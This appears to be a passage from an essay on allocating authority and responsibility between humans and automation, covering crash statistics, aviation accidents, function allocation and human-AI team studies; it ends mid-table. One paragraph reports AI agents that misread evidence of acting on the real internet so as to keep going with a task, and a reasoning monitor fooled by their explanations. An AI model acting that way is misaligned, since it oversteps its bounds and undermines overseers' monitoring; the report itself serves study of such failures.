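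Another argument for keeping people in charge is that the same variability that makes human performance hard to certify also lets people cope with what nobody planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls this variability an indispensable asset and says few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. The crew that saved the earlier Lion Air flight is a fair example. But the person with final responsibility might as easily be the driver who needs 26 seconds as the one who needs two.

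How far the reply succeeds depends on which check has failed. When the human isn't properly informed, the design is usually at fault, and Boeing could have corrected it with a second sensor, a clear alert and proper training. Lost skill can probably be restored through training, though Bainbridge noted that the most successful systems require the most training because their operators hardly ever need to intervene. Keeping people involved is harder, since after four decades of advice they still stop paying attention to machines that nearly always work. A lack of time sometimes can't be fixed. An earlier warning helps only if the machine can foresee the problem, and a person who learns about a nine-second deletion in the eighth second can't stop it, however good the display is.

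In such cases designers can still slow the machine down, make its actions reversible, or refuse to build it. Otherwise, they have to let the machine act without waiting for a human. Billings and Shneiderman both allow this for the fastest tasks. They disagree with supporters of shared responsibility about how many tasks qualify and whether the person nearby should still be responsible for them.

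## Comparing what the human and the machine know about the situation

When a human has no time to act, designers may have to let the machine act alone, and whether that makes people safer depends on what the machine knows. Some supporters of shared responsibility draw a broader conclusion from the machine's knowledge. They argue that a machine as well informed as the driver should share the driver's responsibility, even when the driver does have time. The argument has three premises:

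1. The machine knows the relevant world state about as well as the human does.
2. Authority should follow knowledge.
3. Responsibility should follow authority.

The first premise is factual, and engineers have to test it again for each machine and task. The other two are claims about how people ought to arrange things, so better sensors don't support them. Someone who defends human command can therefore accept that a machine knows as much as the driver and still reject the conclusion.

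### What it means for a machine to know something

Researchers have usually treated situation awareness as something only people have, and machines as part of the surroundings they need to be aware of. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, argue that AI systems working with people need situation awareness of their own. They borrow from earlier research the idea that team members need compatible rather than identical views of the situation, because each has a different job. For example, a computer that controls the brakes needs the distance to the car ahead in metres. The driver doesn't need that figure but does need to know which exit to take.

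Gao and colleagues offer a theoretical framework without an experiment, and the word "awareness" may suggest more than they can establish. For dividing a safety-critical task, it is enough to say that a machine "knows" something when it has correct, current information and uses it to choose what to do. The three levels of situation awareness still apply, so a machine can have one piece of information about a situation and lack another that matters just as much. The Uber test car in Tempe, for example, perceived Elaine Herzberg but could not predict where she was going.

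### A procedure for comparing knowledge

For this reason the comparison should cover one decision at a time. A reviewer lists the facts on which the right choice depends, and for each fact asks:

- Who senses it, and with what?
- How old is the information when the decision has to be made?
- How often is it wrong? Missed dangers and false alarms need separate figures.
- Do the human and the machine rely on the same sensor? If they do, their agreement is not a second opinion.
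- Can each of them tell when the information is wrong?

Suppose a driver is looking away when the car ahead brakes hard, and the decision is whether to brake now. The driver last looked at the road two seconds ago. The car has a forward radar, a sensor on the brake pedal and speed sensors on the wheels, but no rear-facing sensor.

| Fact | Driver's information | Computer's information | Same sensor? | Who would notice an error? |
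|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the car ahead braking hard? | Own eyes, two seconds out of date | Radar, almost current; it can miss a danger or report a false one | No | The driver on looking up; the computer only if another sensor disagrees |
| Is the driver braking? | Direct knowledge | Pedal sensor, current and rarely wrong | No | The driver, if the car brakes harder than expected |
| How fast is this car going? | Speedometer, and a rough impression from the scenery | Wheel sensors, current | Yes: the speedometer displays the wheel sensors' reading | The driver, if the error is large |
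| How slippery is the road? | Sight of rain or ice | An estimate from wheel slip, available only once braking starts | No | Both, but only after braking starts |
| Is another car close behind? | The last look in the mirror | None | No | Neither |

At 70 miles per hour a car travels about 60 metres in two seconds, so the computer knows much more than the driver about the car ahead. Two seconds earlier, they would have known roughly the same amount about it. The driver knows more about the road surface. Neither has current information about the car behind, which matters because needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Judging overall that the computer knows "about as well" as the driver would leave out these differences.

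The table also suggests design changes. A rear sensor would fill the last row, and a camera that checks the radar would help the computer detect its own errors. The computer could also wait longer before judging whether there is danger. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer makes fewer false judgments if it collects information until the last possible moment, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Waiting is therefore more suitable for a computer that is allowed to brake than for one that may only warn.

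"Rarely wrong" is a placeholder in this table. A real review needs error rates measured in the conditions where people will use the system. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the electronics in ordinary cars already detect braking, which is a reason for optimism about the pedal, but judging traffic is much harder.

The procedure's one serious weakness is that it covers only facts that somebody thought to list. It may miss a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress sliding off the lorry ahead. The human abilities that Billings valued, such as reasoning under uncertainty, matter most for facts like these. Unlike a table, a long record of operation in real traffic can show, at least indirectly, how well a machine copes with them.

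### The crash record of driverless cars

The largest such record comes from Waymo, whose taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent rarer, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

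The human figures come from police records and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo's researchers leave out motorways, give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, and raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. An earlier application of this approach, the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The newer data show large differences between the types:

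| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected of human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

These counts ignore fault, which explains much of the second row, because a careful car can still be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often. The distracted driver in the braking case is about to cause the first kind of crash.

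The IIHS study also addresses the concern that Waymo is assessing its own safety. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and was 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The study was not wholly independent, because the mileage data came from Waymo.

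The average human drives an older car without modern safety equipment, but this explains very little of the gap between human drivers' insurance claims and Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers in the latest generation of cars.

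It is harder to say whether the results extend to other companies, since none of them publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by asking what kinds of crash driverless cars have, not how many. Among human drivers, striking and being struck are equally common in rear-end crashes. Driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind. Without the dominant operator the number was about 14, but so few crashes remained that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45. The ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they provoked rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

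Injury figures should be treated with care because, as Jang also found, about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, so there were fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones, but the driverless figure was 44 per cent when the car was occupied. Empty cars thus account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. The IIHS figure of 68 per cent is less affected because it also counts crashes that only damaged vehicles.

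Waymo's crash record is good evidence for the premise about knowledge as applied to its own cars on city streets without snow, but much weaker evidence about other machines. Crash rates also reflect decisions, reactions and driving style. Waymo's cars do not drink or get tired, so they might crash less often than people even if they knew no more about the road. Still, it is difficult to see how a car could avoid 96 per cent of injury crashes at intersections without knowing very well where the other vehicles are. The record also compares the cars with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted. A comparison with drivers who are always sober and attentive would be more useful to anyone replacing a trained operator, but Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for them.

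Crash rates can also miss errors that happen not to cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

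Nobody was hurt, but the case is awkward for both positions. Waymo's software had repeatedly made mistakes about a fact that any driving instructor would put on the list. This time it registered its uncertainty and referred the question to a human remote assistant, as a defender of human command would want, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. A reviewer applying the procedure should include the remote assistant as a separate observer with their own view of the scene and error rate.

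### Errors that the machine cannot detect

The last question in the procedure, whether each party can tell when it is wrong, is often the most important. On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

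*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dives to false data. The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the air around it. One began sending brief false values, or spikes, and labelled many of them as valid. Some of the spikes were in the values for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, whereas the A330 compared three, and the other two were working normally.

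The computers normally used the average of the first two angle readings. If one of these differed too much from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers treated it as a valid reading. None of the faulty unit's self-tests could detect this kind of fault. Reviews, simulations and a safety assessment during the aircraft's development had not revealed the flaw in the algorithm.

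The pilots were also poorly informed. The autopilot disconnected, and they received many warnings, most of them false. A fault in one unit had corrupted both the data the computers used and the data the crew saw, which is why the procedure includes a question about shared sensors. The pilots had other evidence, such as how the aircraft was flying, and the Bureau judged their response timely and appropriate, but they could not have stopped a command that was over in two seconds.

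Flight 72 shows that a machine can act at once, and with full authority, on information that nothing in the system has marked as doubtful. Even with three sensors, an algorithm still has to select which readings to use. The accident does not show that flight computers generally have worse information than pilots. It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, and the Bureau found that this rate was within the limits that regulators accept for a hazard of that severity.

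AI agents built on large language models fail less predictably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five most reliable models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. The researchers estimated that these five would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row, an average of 85.8 per cent of the time.

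If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would answer all 16 tries at a question correctly in only about 61 per cent of cases (0.97^16). The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and about half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Testers can find an error that always occurs by asking once, but an occasional error may not appear until the system is in use. A reviewer who wants to know how often a machine is wrong should therefore ask for results from repeated trials with small changes to the scene.

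Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning hardly helped. With more reasoning, the consistency score of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39 per cent of the cases they failed, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so even the 39 per cent figure does not show that doubt is a useful warning.

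These results don't show that people see better than machines in general. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and dropped those that fewer than three out of four people could answer. Even on the remaining questions, individual people were right only 90.8 per cent of the time. The questions were also about still pictures, whereas a driverless car can measure distance directly and track an object as it moves.

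A machine may also have the right evidence and misinterpret it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In these incidents, models were told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, but they tended to disregard or misread it in ways that favoured carrying on with the task.

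Anthropic first concluded from the models' written reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models' statements about their beliefs did not support so strong a claim. In one experiment, separate copies of a model that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise it as real. By contrast, one type of automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too. Whoever checks an agent's view of the situation should therefore look at the evidence before reading the agent's explanation. Anthropic found less of this bias in its newer models but did not find a single cause.

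### Whether authority should follow knowledge

If a machine passes every part of the comparison, the argument still depends on the premise that authority should follow knowledge. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes applying this principle literally in ports and warehouses, where automated vehicles move goods under a central control system. The central system has an overview of the whole site, while each vehicle has detailed, current information about what is near it. Designers usually decide in advance which of them is in charge. Under the proposed World-Model-Aware Responsibility Framework, authority moves during operation to whichever has the better information.

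The framework places each encounter between a vehicle and another piece of equipment on two axes. One is how automated the other equipment is, and therefore how much of its state it reports. The other is how recent and consistent the central system's information about it is. This gives four zones:

| | Equipment reports its state in detail | Equipment reports little |
|---|---|---|
| **Central information is good** | The central system decides | The vehicle decides during the final approach, then reports back |
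| **Central information is poor** | The vehicle relies on its own sensors and flags the problem | Neither decides: the vehicle stops, escalates and waits for clearance |

Measurable conditions trigger each transfer. Authority passes to the vehicle when it comes within a set distance of the equipment, when its sensor readings differ from the central system's by more than a set amount, when the central information is older than a set limit, or when the equipment is manual or only partly automated. Authority returns to the central system when the encounter is over or the vehicle detects a deadlock, in which neither side can proceed. The receiving side must acknowledge each transfer, so that one side is always in charge.

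The evidence so far is one simulated scenario. The central system sends two vehicles to a transfer point that its outdated information wrongly shows as ready. With fixed authority, both vehicles commit to the transfer point and are deadlocked after 12 seconds. With the framework, authority passes to the first vehicle at 7 seconds as it gets close, its sensors correct the central system's information, and the central system holds the second vehicle back until the point is free. Markaj and colleagues got the same result when they ran the scenario through a standard industrial interface. They set the thresholds by hand and describe choosing them properly as the main unsolved problem.

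The framework arbitrates between two software systems, and applying it to a person and a machine is harder. A driver's knowledge has no time stamp, as a database entry does, although a camera that tracks the driver's eyes could provide a rough substitute. A driver may also need many seconds to take over, whereas software can acknowledge a transfer almost at once. When neither side has good information, a warehouse vehicle can stop, but an aircraft cannot, and a car on a motorway can do so only at some risk.

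The premise also has a logical problem, because a rule that gives authority to whoever knows the situation better doesn't favour either the human or the machine when they know it equally well. Equal knowledge removes one argument for human command, but the decision then has to rest on something else. Often this is time, because the computer can respond faster. Inagaki and Sheridan think it almost obvious that a computer that always knew the right action should be allowed to take it, because people ignore some warnings and need time to interpret the rest.

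The rule that authority should not exceed ability is a better guide than the premise that authority should go to whichever side knows more, because ability depends on time as well as knowledge. Someone also has to judge which side knows more, and on Flight 72 that judgment was the weak point. A designer who transfers authority on this basis has to test the transfer mechanism as thoroughly as the sensors.

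### Whether responsibility should follow authority

The remaining premise is true of role responsibility. If a computer has the authority to brake, it makes sense to assign it the task of detecting danger and braking in time, and to specify how well it must do this. In that sense the argument succeeds, and the machine takes over part of the work of keeping people safe.

The premise does not hold for answerability. The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority sets an upper limit on responsibility, but it doesn't imply that whatever has authority must also be answerable. Better knowledge helps a machine meet only the foresight condition among the conditions for moral responsibility that Porter and colleagues list. It doesn't give the machine the ability to choose otherwise, so someone who thinks that machines can be morally responsible needs a separate argument about choice.

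Among people, too, the person who knows most about a situation is not always the one answerable for it. A front-seat passenger may see the brake lights ahead at least as clearly as the driver does, but nobody would prosecute the passenger for a collision. A driver who was reading a message did not know that the car ahead was braking, but is answerable partly for not knowing. Responsibility depends on who had a duty to know, and that duty depends on how people have divided the task.

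Transferring authority to a machine therefore does not settle who is to blame or liable for how the machine uses it. The people who arrange the transfer can at least make sure that somebody has a duty to correct the machine's errors. After Flight 72, Airbus redesigned the algorithm that had accepted the false readings, and the manufacturer of the faulty unit committed to improving the unit's self-tests.

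## Dividing the task by strengths and weaknesses

The usual method of dividing a task between people and machines is called function allocation. A designer breaks the task into functions, such as measuring the distance to the car ahead or deciding whether to brake, and assigns each one to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. Supporters of shared responsibility depend on this method, so any flaw in it also weakens their position.

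### Fitts's list

The method goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. One aim was to find a general answer to "the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines", and the report listed eleven statements about what each does better. The table paraphrases the list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it in full.

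| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
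| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors qualified their list, which, taken literally, would have designers automate everything on the right and leave everything on the left to people. They compared people only with "present-day machines", warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, and recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills also matter. Their warning was justified, because computers now store and retrieve far more than any person can and recognise many patterns as well as people do. The two headings are therefore more useful today than the entries beneath them.

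The list also gives no guidance for a function that people and machines can both do well, that neither can do well, or that suits the machine in clear weather and the driver in fog. Fitts himself pointed out a deeper problem in 1962, before critics of the list took it up. Once engineers can describe a function exactly, they can usually build a machine to perform it. People are then left with the functions that nobody can describe exactly, which are also the hardest to test.

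Despite this, de Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. But they mean it to explain choices designers have already made, not to guide engineering. Someone dividing a safety-critical task needs finer distinctions than "human" and "machine".

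### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. A common version of the scale runs as follows:

1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
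6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it judges this necessary.
10. The computer decides and acts on everything, and ignores the person.

Billings's "management by consent" corresponds to level 5 and "management by exception" roughly to level 6. The difference matters a great deal for responsibility because, if the person does not respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

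However, a single number describes most systems poorly, because a machine may do nearly all of one kind of work and none of another. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies the stages to braking for the car ahead in three cars with different equipment.

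| Stage | Car with anti-lock brakes only | Car that also has a collision warning | Car that also has automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information: how far away is the car ahead, and how fast is the gap closing? | Driver | Driver and computer | Driver and computer |
| Analysing it: is a collision near? | Driver | Driver and computer | Driver and computer |
| Deciding: brake or not? | Driver | Driver, on the computer's recommendation | Driver, or the computer if the driver has not reacted |
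| Acting: slow the car without locking the wheels | Driver presses the pedal; computer adjusts the pressure | Driver presses the pedal; computer adjusts the pressure | Either one applies the brakes; computer adjusts the pressure |

Dividing the task into these stages narrows the dispute over emergency braking. The computer gathers and analyses the same information whether it warns the driver or brakes, so someone who insists on human command can accept heavy automation of both those stages and object only to the computer deciding to brake. Hardly anyone objects when a computer adjusts the pressure in anti-lock brakes without the driver's approval, because the driver has already decided to stop.

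Automating only the early stages can still be risky. A driver who trusts the warning may stop checking the gap, which in practice leaves the decision to the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens asked designers to choose a provisional level of automation for each stage and then assess how it affects the person's workload, situation awareness, skill and tendency to trust the machine without checking. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors could cause.

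### Why strengths do not simply add up

Suppose drivers who control the car themselves notice 95 out of 100 hazards, and a computer is better at holding speed and distance. If a designer gives speed and distance to the computer and leaves hazards to the driver, the designer can't assume the driver will still notice 95, because that figure came from people who were busy driving. The driver now has little to do between hazards, and the designer has no measurement of how many a driver will notice under those conditions.

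Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make this objection to function allocation as a whole. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for Fitts's list.) They argue that automation changes how people work and makes them adapt their skills and routines, so nobody can predict the result by assuming that a machine can take over one part of the task while the rest stays the same. Dekker later added that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Loss of skill is the best-known example. Dekker and Woods want designers to stop refining lists of who does what and instead ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

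*Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, a review of the field, says that dividing a task creates new work in coordination, and that each party must be capable of everything it has been given, including that coordination. Comparing abilities one function at a time would miss whether one party can handle its functions together. For example, a pilot may be able to fly an approach, answer the radio and keep track of what the autopilot is about to do, but not all at the same moment.

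Defenders of function allocation, such as de Winter and Dodou, reasonably answer that theories of human-machine teamwork are hard to test and don't help a designer decide whether to automate a given function. They also cite Gavan Lintern's remark that nobody can abandon the question of who does what and still expect engineers to listen. For example, a designer must decide whether a person or a machine applies the brakes.

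Both sides are partly right, and their advice is compatible. The designer needs a first allocation, but should treat it as a hypothesis about how the human and machine will perform together. Their separate scores can justify building a prototype, but only testing them together can confirm the hypothesis. SafeTeam, a European aviation project, works roughly this way. CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation* traces the project's method back to Fitts and describes three phases, repeated where needed: analysing the task, applying principles of teamwork to the design, and assessing the result. The project chose two assistants as test cases, one to help air traffic controllers plan and supervise airspace and one to warn pilots of an unstable approach to landing.

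### Mapping who depends on whom

Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2014, is the most developed attempt to answer Dekker and Woods without giving up on allocation. The designer still lists the functions and the abilities each requires. But for each possible performer, the designer also asks whether the other party's support is necessary, merely helpful or impossible. Dependence is "hard" if the function fails without the support, and "soft" if the support only makes it quicker or more reliable. Here is how part of such an analysis might look for a car:

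| Function and performer | Support from the other party | Dependence | What the designer must therefore provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes for the car ahead | Computer warns | Soft | A warning early enough for the driver to use |
| Computer brakes for the car ahead | Driver cancels needless braking | Soft | A signal that braking is about to start, and a control that cancels it |
| Computer drives on the motorway but cannot leave it | Driver takes over at the exit | Hard | A handover long enough for slow drivers |

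Fitts's list has no equivalent of the last column, which turns the vague demand for teamwork into requirements that engineers can build and test. The column also shows where promised support would not work. For example, if braking starts and finishes within a second, the driver cannot cancel it in time, so the designer should not count the driver as a safeguard.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, extend the method beyond ability by also asking, for each role, whether the actor is willing to perform it and whether outside conditions, including permissions, allow it. For example, someone may be happy to carry a light box alone, refuse to carry it with a robot, and accept the robot's help with a heavy one. A designer can use permissions to record that a machine must not make a decision even though it is able to. The evaluation so far consists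 of interviews and a discussion with a total of nine people about a search and rescue scenario. The participants thought the method was promising as a decision aid, but nobody has yet shown that teams designed with it perform better.

Knowing who depends on whom doesn't determine who should think about the consequences. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), from Bristol and other British universities, propose that designers also mark the description of a task with decision points, where an actor has a choice of actions, and responsibility points, where an actor identifies the consequences of its decision.

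An emergency brake shows why it is worth marking both decision points and responsibility points. The computer reaches a decision point when it detects a closing gap and can brake now or wait. Braking could cause a rear-end collision, which neither a computer without a rear-facing sensor nor a driver looking elsewhere can foresee. The task then has a decision point without a matching responsibility point. The designer has to supply one, either by adding a rear-facing sensor or by weighing the risk of rear-end collisions when setting the brake's threshold.

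In a later paper, *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) argue that responsibility itself cannot be given to the AI, and that organisations must build human oversight into the work around it. For example, if an AI system schedules road maintenance, highway engineers might need a new role confirming its schedule, or traffic managers might take on scheduling. Either change would require more coordination with everyone else. This is the effect Dekker and Woods described, but here the designers look for the new human work in advance. The approach is at an early stage, and the paper includes a list of open questions.

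### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Function allocation is meant to help people and machines do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

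On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If performance were the only concern, it would have been better on average to give the task to the stronger of the two.

The average conceals opposite results. When people were better than the AI to begin with, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team of researchers, using the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, obtained both results:

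| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. People who are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

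In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the results mainly concern this simple form of human command. They weaken the argument for giving a person the last word on every case even where the machine is clearly more accurate. They are much less informative about function allocation, because only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, but the estimate was so uncertain (g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87) that the true effect could be a loss.

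The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a possible gain when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or a picture (g = 0.19, not clearly different from zero). Most of the safety-critical decisions discussed so far are choices among fixed options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

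These experiments are dated, because they used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. The participants were often students or paid online workers, and results varied enormously between experiments. But if the pattern holds, better AI systems will make the problem worse by moving more tasks into the group where adding a person reduced accuracy.

More recent work suggests that the experiments put their human participants at a disadvantage. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and recorded what participants had been able to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten of the 74 studies included such feedback.

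| What participants received | Together, compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the AI, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations from the AI, and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This would account for the earlier finding that explanations don't help. A confident explanation is persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong, and people can learn which explanations to discount only if they find out whether the answers were right. The evidence is weak, because no study varied feedback while holding everything else constant, and the better result comes from 24 comparisons and has an interval that includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test the idea directly.

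How soon feedback can arrive matters a lot in a safety-critical task. A person who checks parcels for misread labels may learn of a mistake the same day. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI system and sends a patient home may not find out for two years, or may never find out.

### Reading mammograms with AI

Breast screening provides the strongest test of a divided task, because researchers have measured how the whole arrangement performs in ordinary use and waited for the outcomes. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

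The AI system scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas on the images. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. In terms of the four stages, the system did part of the analysis and made one decision, whether one or two radiologists would read each examination.

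The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | Reading with AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
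| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it succeeded. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12 per cent claims more than the trial showed, because a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.41). The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), though it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

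The arrangement also cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent and detected 29 per cent more cancers without more false positives, according to earlier analyses reported in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. When the final results appeared in January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

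Both sides of the wider dispute can cite this trial. Defenders of human command can point out that a radiologist decided every case. Supporters of shared responsibility can reply that the AI's sorting removed the second radiologist for most women, and that this worked. The trial did not test the AI reading alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologist made the results more or less accurate than the AI alone. It also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the highlighting.

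MASAI partly answers Dekker and Woods. Its results come from radiologists whose work had already changed, so the results include any effect the AI had on their attention and habits during the trial. The results would not show a gradual loss of skill over ten years.

### Sending each case to the better reader

MASAI gave more human attention to riskier cases. Another possibility is to send each case to whichever reader, human or machine, is likely to do less harm on it. The expected loss of giving a case to a reader is

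(chance of a miss × cost of a miss) + (chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 60 show a disease. Missing the disease counts as 20 units of harm and a false alarm counts as 1. The images are clear in 800 of the scans and unclear in the other 200 because of scars or movement. All these numbers are invented, and the disease is far more common here than in real screening.

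| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
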